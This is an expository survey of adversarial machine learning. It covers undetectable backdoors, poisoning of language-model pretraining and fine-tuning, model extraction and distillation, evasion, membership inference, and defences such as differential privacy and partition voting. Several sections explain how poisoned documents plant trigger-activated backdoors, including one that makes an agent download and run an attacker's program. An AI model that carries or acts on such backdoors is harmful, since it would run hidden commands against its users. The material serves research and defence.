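The other two constructions withstand inspection. Both apply to learning methods that choose features at random and then fit a simple rule to them. The contractor uses the promised data and code and follows every step of the algorithm, but takes the random numbers from a rigged source that no efficient test can tell from a fair one. This breaks the assumption that the contractor runs the training honestly.

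Testing on fresh data must fail to detect any such backdoor. If honest training produces an accurate classifier, a less accurate backdoored one could be detected by measuring its accuracy. The same reasoning undermines tests for robustness. A contractor could deliver a classifier that looks exactly like a perfectly robust one, even though every input can be disguised so that the classifier gets it wrong.

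The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden under full inspection cover two simple learning methods, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training algorithms can hide backdoors equally well. The guarantees also hold only against efficient tests, because a client with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A client who cannot tell whether a filter has a backdoor may still be able to tell that a particular message is setting one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

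1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and an original rule f from H.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored rule f* from H, which must disagree with f on x* but may disagree with it on at most a share γ of D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and an ordinary message from D, or f* and the trigger. The defender, who can also draw more messages from D, has to say which pair it is.

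The random draw in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, or see it before choosing f, they could make the original and backdoored rules look alike. For instance, if each rule flags exactly one message, the attacker could start with the rule that flags x* and replace it with one that flags a different message. The defender would see a rule that flags exactly one message in either case.

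If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − dγ, ignoring a constant, and never less than one half. So as the classes grow, the defender wins almost every time if and only if γ is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension determines this much as it determines PAC learnability.

To detect a trigger, the defender draws some messages from D, labels them with the rule they were given, trains a new rule on those labels and applies it to the suspicious message. They repeat this many times. If most of the new rules label the message differently from the given rule, it is probably a trigger. Each training sample must be small enough that it is unlikely to include a message on which f and f* disagree, yet large enough to learn from. For the 20-word lists and γ = 1/100,000, samples of about 20,000 messages meet both requirements, and the proof shows that the defender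 has a 99.7% chance of winning. The method adapts the voting learner that Hanneke and colleagues used against instance-targeted poisoning.

If γ is as large as 1/d, the defender may be unable to do better than guessing. The attacker takes d equally common messages that H can label in every possible way and changes the label of one. The other messages then give the defender no information about the original label.

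With limited computing time, the defender can still win for any class that has an efficient PAC learner, as long as γ is small enough. Efficient learning is not always necessary, as decision trees show. A decision tree computes its answer from a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally common, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to lie at the end of a long series of questions, which ordinary inputs rarely reach, so the defender only has to count the questions.

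However, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small computer circuits. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be obfuscated so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker hides a single changed answer inside an obfuscated program whose other answers look random.

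The defender's success in this game is compatible with the undetectable backdoors, because Goldwasser and colleagues' client has to judge a classifier without seeing a suspicious input, whereas Christiano and colleagues' defender receives the input along with the rule. A bank might be unable to find the altered loan applications among all possible ones, yet be able to recognise one when somebody submits it. The loan firm also computes its triggers with a key, while the trigger in the game is drawn from D and the attacker cannot influence it. When H is rich enough to contain obfuscated programs, both papers give negative results for efficient defenders.

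### What poisoned labels can plant

An attacker who can only label training examples cannot use this kind of cryptography to hide a trigger condition, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If V reaches the training procedure only through the labels of poisoned examples, and the finished model applies V correctly, then the procedure has learned V from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of such examples can run the same procedure and obtain a rule about as accurate. If no efficient algorithm can learn V, training cannot install it.

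Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when V depended on one secret position in the input. Both stayed at chance level when V depended on a key that made learning V a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers, and getting one may be the hardest part in practice. It covers only reconstructing the trigger condition, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It also doesn't restrict the contractor, who can write a secret into the weights or the random numbers without using the labels. This is a good reason for a classification of attacks to separate control of the data from control of the algorithm, even when both produce a backdoor that looks the same from outside.

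### The 250-document experiment

Data poisoning is also a concern for language models, which train on far more data than spam filters. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then post-train it to follow instructions. Researchers had usually measured an attacker's power over pretraining as the percentage of the text the attacker controlled. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of poisoned documents was a better measure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

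Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest models got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double the usual amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

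The attack's success was measured by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the increase with 250 exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

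Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They continued the training of an existing model with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. In fine-tuning, where developers adjust a finished model on a smaller data set, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers.

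The experiment is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model was small by the standards of commercial systems. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

### Later tests

Later experiments support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the figure of 250 has not held for other attacks. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models answer "Sure" to harmful requests. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, and results were similar for data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Only 60–80% of the answers went on to include harmful content.

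In *SilentCall* (2026), making an AI agent, a model that operates software, issue hidden commands took many more poisoned examples. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no attack succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples did not decide the outcome, since 750 examples were 49% of the smallest data set. Clean examples mattered, however, because they kept the model from issuing the hidden commands when there was no trigger.

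In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of post-training, which the 250-document experiment did not. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents described, in ordinary prose, a rule linking a trigger to a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. When the trigger was a certain kind of file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The 0.6-billion-parameter agent did so on 13.1%.

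The attack became much weaker with less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. An attacker who needs a backdoor to survive post-training may therefore need far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their comparison of model sizes cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

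Whether larger models are easier targets seems to depend on what the attacker plants. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used fake public comments to make models favour one name over another, with no trigger. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The type of planted behaviour may matter because clean post-training corrects behaviour that appears in ordinary answers but rarely changes behaviour that needs a trigger.

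*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the count of poisoned examples as a measure. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists produced without the name or the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. In a data set of 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

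Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on poisoned examples associates the behaviour with the task of listing numbers, which every example shares, and so does not show it on other questions. Clean examples of the same task prevent this, because only the name then distinguishes the poisoned examples. Clean data also strengthened a backdoor in a small image classifier. With 500 mislabelled digits that carried a white patch in the training data, the patch fooled the classifier on 9.8% of test images of other digits. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised this to 60.5%. The German experiment still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, but the effect of a given number depended on the clean data used with them.

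### Count, fraction and the bounds on η

As the training set grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a share η that approaches zero, and the classical bounds imply that the error an attacker can force also approaches zero. For η = 0.00016%, the malicious-noise limit of η/(1 − η) is also about 0.00016%. The 250-document attack is consistent with this limit because the limit applies to average error on inputs from D, and ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. A model can produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears and still have almost the same average error as before.

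The poison's share of the data matters again if the trigger is common. Suppose one message in 100,000 is an honest one containing "qzx", and the attacker plants 370 messages that contain only "qzx" and are labelled "spam". In a million clean messages, about ten contradict the poison, so ERM still puts "qzx" on the list. In a hundred million, about 1,000 do, and ERM leaves it off. The planted messages have to outnumber the honest ones containing the trigger, so the poison's share of the data must exceed the trigger's share of ordinary mail. When the attack succeeds, it adds an error of one in 100,000 on D, well within the limit for that η.

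The bounds for instance-targeted poisoning are compatible with the experiment, though this is less obvious because they concern the failure of a single prediction. Gao and colleagues' guarantee for a shrinking η averages over targets drawn from D, which would hardly ever include a triggered input. It also requires a special learner, such as one that subsamples. A random thousandth of the training text would have a 78% chance of containing none of the 250 documents. Developers train on all the text, so the guarantee does not cover their models.

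The poisoned fraction of the training data is still the natural unit for measuring attacks that damage ordinary performance. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. This loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction, with an exponent that varied with model size and training length. Under such a law, adding clean text to a fixed amount of poison reduces the harm. Halder and colleagues used larger fractions than backdoor researchers do because they were measuring overall quality.

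A limit on the poisoned share of training data can therefore protect average performance and still allow a backdoor. If a developer could guarantee that no more than 0.01% of a 260-billion-token training set was poisoned, that 0.01% could still contain about 15,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, some sixty times as many as their attack needed.

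## Attacks that only query the model

Anyone who can send the spam filter 20 one-word messages can copy its word list without changing the filter. With the same access, an attacker could look for the smallest rewording that would get an advertisement past the filter, or try to find out whose mail the operator used to train it.

### Extraction is learning with the roles reversed

In model extraction, the attacker takes the place of the learner in Valiant's original model, and the victim's filter is the oracle that labels the learner's messages. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, define the attack as a game:

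1. A server holds a secret rule h from a class H that the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a message x and the server answers h(x). They repeat this up to q times, and the attacker may use earlier answers to choose later messages.
3. The attacker outputs a rule g and wins if its error, measured against h, is at most ε.

The definition requires the attacker to win with high probability for every h in H. This is close to the PAC definition, with h in place of the correct rule c. If h wrongly blocks a job offer, a good copy blocks it too. The attacker's learning problem is therefore realizable even if no rule in H fits the operator's real mail.

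Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that any algorithm that learns H from queries of its own choosing is also an extraction attack. An ordinary PAC learner also works if the attacker has some typical mail. The attacker can have the filter label 370 messages and pick any word list that fits those labels. With 99% probability, that list agrees with the filter on at least 95% of mail. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports more generally that an attacker can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier that can be efficiently learned.

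Choosing the queries can greatly reduce the number an attacker needs. Suppose a filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, flags it if the score is at least some threshold t, and the scores are spread evenly. A learner with random labelled examples can use the lowest score labelled "spam" as its estimate of t. This estimate is too high by more than 0.001 only if no example falls in the interval of length 0.001 just above t. With m examples, this has probability 0.999^m, which drops to 1% at about 4,600 examples.

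An attacker who can compose a message with any score first queries one that scores 0.5. The answer shows which half of the range contains t, and the attacker next queries the middle of that half. After ten queries the remaining interval has length 1/1,024, so the attacker knows t to within 0.001, with no chance of failure. Making the copy a thousand times more precise takes ten more queries, whereas a learner with random examples would need a thousand times as many examples.

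The comparison is fair only because the scores are evenly spread. If nearly all mail scored between 0.7000 and 0.7005, a threshold off by 0.001 could misclassify most of it. An attacker who knows nothing about D can't measure error on it, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues use other measures, such as the distance between the true weights and the copied ones. For a linear classifier with 64 measurements, their attack brought this distance below 0.0001 with 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices.

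*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) questions whether extraction is usually this easy. It notes that researchers in active learning, where a learner also chooses its examples, report less impressive results on complex models. It attributes most of extraction's apparent success to data the attackers already had, and recommends testing attackers who start with little or no data.

### What each answer gives away

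Extraction became a practical concern when companies began to sell predictions from models hosted on their servers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, found that the services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML returned a confidence value with each label. In logistic regression, a common type of weighted filter, the confidence is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

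where w·x is the total weight of the words in the message and b is a constant. Therefore ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, and each answer gives one linear equation. With 20 words there are 21 unknowns, so 21 queries are enough: an empty message reveals b, and each one-word message then reveals one weight.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two logistic regression models on Amazon with 650 and 1,485 queries, the larger in two and a half minutes. They copied two decision trees on BigML with 1,150 and 4,013 queries, using the confidence values to help identify which path through the tree an input had followed. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Using only labels, the researchers could still make copies that matched on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

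An operator might try giving some wrong answers on purpose. If each answer is wrong independently with probability ρ < 1/2, the attacker can repeat every query and take the majority. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this multiplies the number of queries by

8·ln(q/δ)/(1 − 2ρ)²,

where q is the number needed without noise. The (1 − 2ρ)² term is the same one that appeared in Angluin and Laird's bound for random label errors. A more efficient attack copied the classifier with 64 measurements at ρ = 0.4 for $3.65. Honest customers, meanwhile, would have received wrong answers 40% of the time.

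Language models return whole passages of text, which gives an attacker much more information. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, study an attacker who supplies the beginning of a text and receives a random continuation. A model has rank S if S numbers can summarise any beginning so that the probability of every continuation is a linear function of those numbers. Liu and Moitra prove that an attacker can copy any model of rank S, to any desired accuracy, with a number of queries polynomial in S, the vocabulary size, the text length and the inverse of the permitted error.

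Being able to choose the beginning matters because the class includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model. These are probably hard to learn from random samples alone, because they can encode the odd-or-even rules with noisy labels that some encryption schemes rely on. Liu and Moitra chose low-rank models because they are mathematically tractable, so the theorem does not show how many queries it would take to learn a commercial model.

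Companies that copy commercial models usually want a model's abilities more than its exact behaviour. They use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or only about 670 exchanges per account. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had left distillers with around 90 to 99 percent less data.

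The information an interface reveals still affects how well these attacks work, as it did with confidence values. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. A model trained on Claude's full written reasoning scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six extraction attacks, using a model with 70 billion parameters as the victim and one with 8 billion as the copy. Most comparisons allowed 1,000 queries. They measured the copy's ability on new tasks separately from how closely it imitated the victim. The ranking of the attacks depended on the measure, and a single error ε against h captures only the imitation.

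### Getting past a filter without copying it

A spammer can succeed without a copy of the filter by finding a message that gets through and still sells the product. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) defines this problem. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it accepts. A cost function assigns a number to every message, such as the number of words that differ from the spammer's ideal advertisement. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter accepts.

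A class of filters is ACRE learnable (short for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if an attacker can always find an accepted message with this minimal cost, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. If the attacker can always get within k times the minimal cost, the class is ACRE k-learnable. Unlike the definition of PAC learning, this one involves no distribution D, and the attacker doesn't need to learn most of the filter's behaviour.

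For filters that give each word a weight, Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether a particular word ever affects the answer. But if every changed word costs the same, an attacker can easily get within twice the minimal cost:

1. Start with the accepted message and list its differences from the ideal advertisement.
2. Undo any single change if the filter still accepts the result.
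3. Replace any two changes with one new change if the filter still accepts the result.
4. Repeat until neither step is possible.

Suppose the attacker stops at a message with more than twice as many changes as the message that needs the fewest. Apart from any changes the two messages share, the most helpful change in the message with the fewest must lower the spam score by more than the two least helpful changes in the attacker's message combined. The attacker could have replaced those two changes with that one, so the procedure would not have stopped.

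Lowd and Meek tested a faster version on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 23,000 English words to add or remove, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. With only the 1,000 most common words, it changed 34 words and took 25,000 queries. In all the settings they tried, the median attack changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and no attack changed over 50% more. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a word that affected the filter's answer, which were 16% of runs against the naive Bayes filter and 28% against the other.

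*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies filters for which either the flagged or the accepted inputs form a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Copying such a filter can take a number of queries exponential in the number of measurements of each input, but finding a nearly minimal change that gets an input past the filter takes only polynomially many.

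The case where the flagged set is convex shows why. Suppose an input has 50 measurements and the attacker wants to evade the filter with the smallest total change to them. To test whether a total change of C is enough, the attacker applies all of it to one measurement at a time, in each direction, which takes 100 queries. If the filter flags all 100 results, convexity implies that it flags every other input within a total change of C too. If it accepts one, the attacker has an evasion with a total change of C. Halving the range of possible totals ten times takes 1,000 queries. This finds the smallest total change to within a thousandth of the original range, but reveals almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

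Evading a model can also be harder than copying it. Lowd and Meek describe a filter that accepts only two messages, one of which the attacker knows. With 20 candidate words, the rule "flag everything" disagrees with this filter on only two of the 1,048,576 possible messages, so by that measure it is an excellent copy. But if the other accepted message suits the attacker better, the attacker can find it only by luck or by trying messages one after another.

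### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a record they already have was in the training sample S. If S came from one clinic's patients, the answer may reveal that somebody was treated there. NIST also lists data reconstruction, in which the attacker recovers training records, and property inference, in which they learn a fact about the training set as a whole.

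A PAC guarantee does not limit these attacks. Suppose a learner finds a word list that fits its sample S and then stores all of S inside the filter. The filter outputs 100% confidence for messages it has stored and 95% for all others. Risk depends only on the labels, so 370 messages still give the same guarantee. But anyone can find out with a single query whether a message was in S.

Some real models store training records. Tramèr and colleagues note that kernel logistic regression builds its rule from training examples, so copying the model also recovers significant information about individual records.

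A filter's labels alone can reveal whether a message was in its training sample, even if the filter stores no messages. The elimination algorithm removes a word from its list if the word appears in an honest training message. Suppose "biopsy" is one of the 20 candidate words and occurs in one honest message in 10,000, and an attacker wants to know whether a patient's message containing it was among the 370 training messages. The attacker sends the filter the single word "biopsy". If the filter flags it, the patient's message was not in the sample. If the filter accepts it, some honest training message contained the word, and the chance that at least one other training message did is only 3.6%. If the patient's message was as likely as not to be in the sample, the attacker's guess is right 98% of the time.

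### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what any attacker can infer about a single record. A randomised learner L is ε_priv-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

Pr[L(S) ∈ B] ≤ e^(ε_priv) · Pr[L(S′) ∈ B].

A slightly weaker version adds a very small number, δ_priv, to the right-hand side.

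If S and S′ are equally likely beforehand, an attacker can correctly guess which one the learner used with probability at most e^(ε_priv)/(1 + e^(ε_priv)). This limit is 52.5% for ε_priv = 0.1 and 73% for ε_priv = 1. It holds no matter how many queries the attacker makes, even if they have the complete filter and every other training record.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only individual records. An attacker can still copy a differentially private word list with 20 queries, or use the filter to estimate what share of the training mail was spam. NIST classifies both membership inference and model extraction as privacy attacks, but a defence against membership inference may do nothing to prevent model extraction.

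A private spam filter needs more data, but not prohibitively more. A private learner can choose a word list at random, as Chornomaz and colleagues' learner did, with probability proportional to e^(−ε_priv·k/2), where k is the number of mistakes the list makes on S. Replacing one message in S changes each k by at most 1. Each list's weight and the total weight therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε_priv/2), so each list's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε_priv).

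The correct list makes no mistakes and has weight 1. A list with risk above ε has an expected weight below (1 − ε(1 − e^(−ε_priv/2)))^m. Adding this up over all the lists, as in the original counting argument, gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − e^(−ε_priv/2))).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the filter needs 370 messages without privacy, 939 at ε_priv = 1, and 7,574 at ε_priv = 0.1.

### Classes that no private learner can learn

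The formula is useless if H is infinite, and a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that learning is possible. Whether learning is possible depends instead on the Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, which is defined by a different game. In each round, an adversary presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then announces the correct one. At least one rule in H must fit all the labels announced so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force on every deterministic learner.

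The Littlestone dimension of the word lists is 20, the same as their VC dimension. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the VC dimension is 1 but the Littlestone dimension is infinite. The adversary presents 0.5 and announces that the learner's prediction was wrong, which confines the threshold to one half of the range. The adversary then presents the midpoint of that half, and can repeat this forever. An attacker uses the same halving to copy a threshold with few queries.

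Noga Alon, Roi Livni, Maryanthe Malliaris and Shay Moran proved in 2019 that any class with a differentially private PAC learner has a finite Littlestone dimension. Mark Bun, Livni and Moran proved the converse in 2020. Both results use the version of differential privacy with a small δ_priv. An ordinary learner can find a threshold with error at most 0.001 from about 4,600 examples, whatever D is, but the 2019 result implies that no private learner can guarantee this, however many examples it has.

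The ordinary learner is not private because its threshold is the score of an actual training message, the lowest-scoring spam in the sample. An attacker can recover that score to any number of digits by binary search with queries to the model. A private learner cannot depend so heavily on one record. But the scores of all the mail may lie in a tiny interval, and when there are infinitely many places that interval could be, the learner cannot find it privately.

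The theorem is less discouraging in practice because computers store scores with a limited number of digits, which leaves only finitely many thresholds to choose from. With N possible scores, the known lower bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to log* N, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. For N = 2^64, log* N is 5. If the operator knows that scores are evenly spread, they can also choose privately from a fixed set of evenly spaced thresholds, even when the scores have infinitely many digits.

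### Changing and observing

Attacks that only query the model are better classified by what the adversary can observe as well as what the adversary can change. This separates an attacker who sees only labels from one who also sees confidence values, and one who chooses the queries from one who only watches the answers to other people's queries. The theory of poisoning and evasion starts with only what the adversary can change. Attackers who only query the model change nothing, so that criterion cannot distinguish between someone stealing the model, a spammer testing disguises and someone looking for a patient's record.

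Attackers who make changes also benefit from observation. A poisoner who knows the test message can force more error than one who doesn't, and an evader who has seen h can exploit a mistake the defender never noticed. The longer question therefore improves the classification of these attacks too.

Attacks that only query the model can have different goals, and each goal has its own measure of success. An attacker can use the same 20 answers to copy the filter or to test whether a particular message was in the training sample. The theory measures copying by how often the copy disagrees with h, and the membership test by how much better than chance the attacker can guess. For evasion by probing, it uses the cost of the attacker's message relative to the lowest-cost message the filter accepts. All three measures differ from the filter's risk on D.

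It is also harder to limit what attackers can observe than what they can change. An operator could in principle stop outsiders from changing any training data, but the operator has to answer customers' queries, and an attacker can be a customer.

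## Defences and what each one guarantees

An operator who has to answer customers' queries can limit how much each answer reveals and how many answers each account gets. Other defences clean the training data, limit the influence of each training example, train the filter against altered inputs, let it decline to answer, or repair it after delivery. Some of these have proven guarantees, while others have only withstood the attacks tried against them.

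### Three lists of defences

Barreno and colleagues matched defences to the axes of their taxonomy. In 2006 they suggested regularisation, a penalty on complicated rules, against causative attacks, hiding information against exploratory attacks, and randomisation against targeted attacks. By 2010 they had added more specific methods for causative attacks, including RONI, robust statistics and a scheme that combines the advice of several classifiers, called experts, giving more weight to those with better records. In some versions of this scheme, the combined classifier's average loss approaches that of the best single expert, even if the attacker changes tactics in every round.

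In 2016 Papernot and colleagues grouped defences by the property they provide: robustness when the distribution changes between training and use, privacy, or fairness and accountability. They put both data cleaning and adversarial training under robustness, although the first deals with poisoning and the second with evasion.

NIST lists mitigations under each attack. This suits an engineer who knows which attack to expect, but it separates methods that work the same way. Differential privacy appears under targeted poisoning, model poisoning and privacy attacks. Training many models and combining their predictions by vote appears as "robust training" against availability poisoning and as a "certified defense" against backdoors.

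None of these lists is organised by the strength of each defence's guarantee. The strongest kind is a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a particular prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) contrasts such guarantees with the older ones from PAC learning, which limit only the average error. Many defences have neither kind of proof, only test results. The table sorts the main defences by what they do.

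| What the defence does | Threat model | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans data: rejects examples that harm accuracy | Attacker adds training examples | Tested only | Repeated training; some honest examples lost |
| Cleans data: robust statistics | Attacker corrupts a limited share of the training data | Proved on average, under assumptions about honest data | Rare honest examples may count for nothing |
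| Limits influence: trains on disjoint parts and votes | Attacker inserts or removes a limited number of training examples | Proved for each input | Less data per model; many models to run |
| Limits influence: differential privacy | Attacker changes up to k training examples | Proved for each input, as a limit on probabilities | More data or lower accuracy |
| Trains for altered inputs: adversarial training | Attacker picks any input in U(x) | Tested only, for neural networks | Slower training; lower ordinary accuracy |
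| Trains for altered inputs: randomised smoothing | Attacker moves an input a limited distance | Proved for each input, with a small chance of error | Thousands of runs per prediction |
| Abstains: robustly reliable learners | Attacker corrupts a limited share of the training data and knows the target | Proved for each input, if H contains a perfect rule | Unanswered messages |
| Abstains: learning with arbitrary test inputs | Attacker chooses any test inputs; training data is honest | Proved on average | Unanswered messages; needs a batch of inputs |
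| Repairs: backdoor removal without detection | Attacker supplies the model | Proved for a few kinds of correct rule | Many runs per prediction |
| Restricts queries | Attacker only queries the model | Mostly tested | Less useful answers for customers |

### Cleaning the training data

RONI tests the effect of each new message before it enters the training set. The operator trains several small filters with and without the message, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If the message lowers accuracy far more than ordinary messages do, the operator rejects it.

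Barreno and colleagues also tested RONI, which had succeeded against the dictionary attack, on inboxes of about 1,000 messages with no attack. It rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter then recognised 95% of honest mail instead of 97%, and 87% of spam instead of 80%, so some of the rejected messages had been making the filter less accurate overall.

RONI rejected only 7% of the focused attack's messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. The quiz set seldom contains anything like the target, so misclassifying that one message does not lower the measured accuracy. An unoptimised version of RONI also made training about a hundred times slower, and Barreno and colleagues warned that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam.

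Other cleaning methods look for examples that differ from the rest. NIST reports that they work best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and that two well-known methods failed against correctly labelled backdoor examples in malware classifiers. Part of the difficulty, according to a result NIST cites, is that nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without some assumption about the attack. For example, 370 spam messages containing "qzx" may be poison, or they may mention a real product called Qzx.

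Robust statistics limits the influence of bad examples without having to identify them. It replaces quantities that one extreme value can distort with ones that stay reliable unless many values are corrupted. Suppose a traffic detector learns the normal load on a route from 101 measurements. An attacker who controls one of them can push the average as high as they like, but the median stays within the range of the honest measurements until the attacker controls 51. Statisticians call the fraction of corrupted values at which an estimate fails this way its breakdown point, which is about one half for the median.

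According to NIST, researchers repaired a network traffic detector in this way. The original found the directions in which traffic varied most, as measured by the variance, which a few large bursts can inflate. The repaired version instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.

A common method for classifiers is loss trimming, in which the learner fits a rule, sets aside the examples that fit it worst, and fits again. Proofs that such methods work usually assume something about the honest distribution, for instance that honest examples are not too far from one another. Rare honest examples can violate that assumption. In the earlier example, spam that only "casino" would catch made up one message in 500. A learner that starts with a list lacking "casino" and discards the worst-fitting 1% of its sample may discard all of that spam, which leaves a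 gap in the filter that an evader can exploit.

### Training on disjoint parts and voting

Levine and Feizi's method needs no assumption about what poison looks like. Like the learners for instance-targeted poisoning, it splits the training data into blocks, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. A fixed function of each training example determines its block. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values.

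An inserted example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models split 620 to 380 in favour of "honest". Each vote that switches reduces the lead of 240 by two. After 119 switches the count is 501 to 499, so no 119 inserted examples can change the answer. With 120, the attacker might force a tie. In general, if the winning label has n₁ votes and the other has n₂, the answer is safe against (n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2 insertions or removals, rounded down. (If the winning label also wins ties, the 1 drops out.)

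Altering an example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new one may enter another. The vote of 620 to 380 is therefore safe against 59 altered examples. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, including which part each example will enter. It also holds if they know the target, so it covers instance-targeted poisoning. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it covers backdoors too, provided the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

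Training has to be exactly repeatable, or one new example could change models trained on other parts of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

The certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, which doesn't help if 620 models were already wrong. Each model is also trained on little data. A filter with 20 candidate words would need 370,000 messages for each of 1,000 parts to have the 370 that the PAC bound requires. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters. At least half of the test images kept their correct label against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs.

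If the attacker can change only labels, each model can learn from all the images but only the labels in its own part. This version kept at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images safe against more than 300 false labels.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi trained smaller networks on smaller parts of a data set of 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories. Sixteen networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but they took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images instead of 15. To estimate how many parts a data set can support, Wang and Feizi suggest dividing its size by the number of examples that one model needs.

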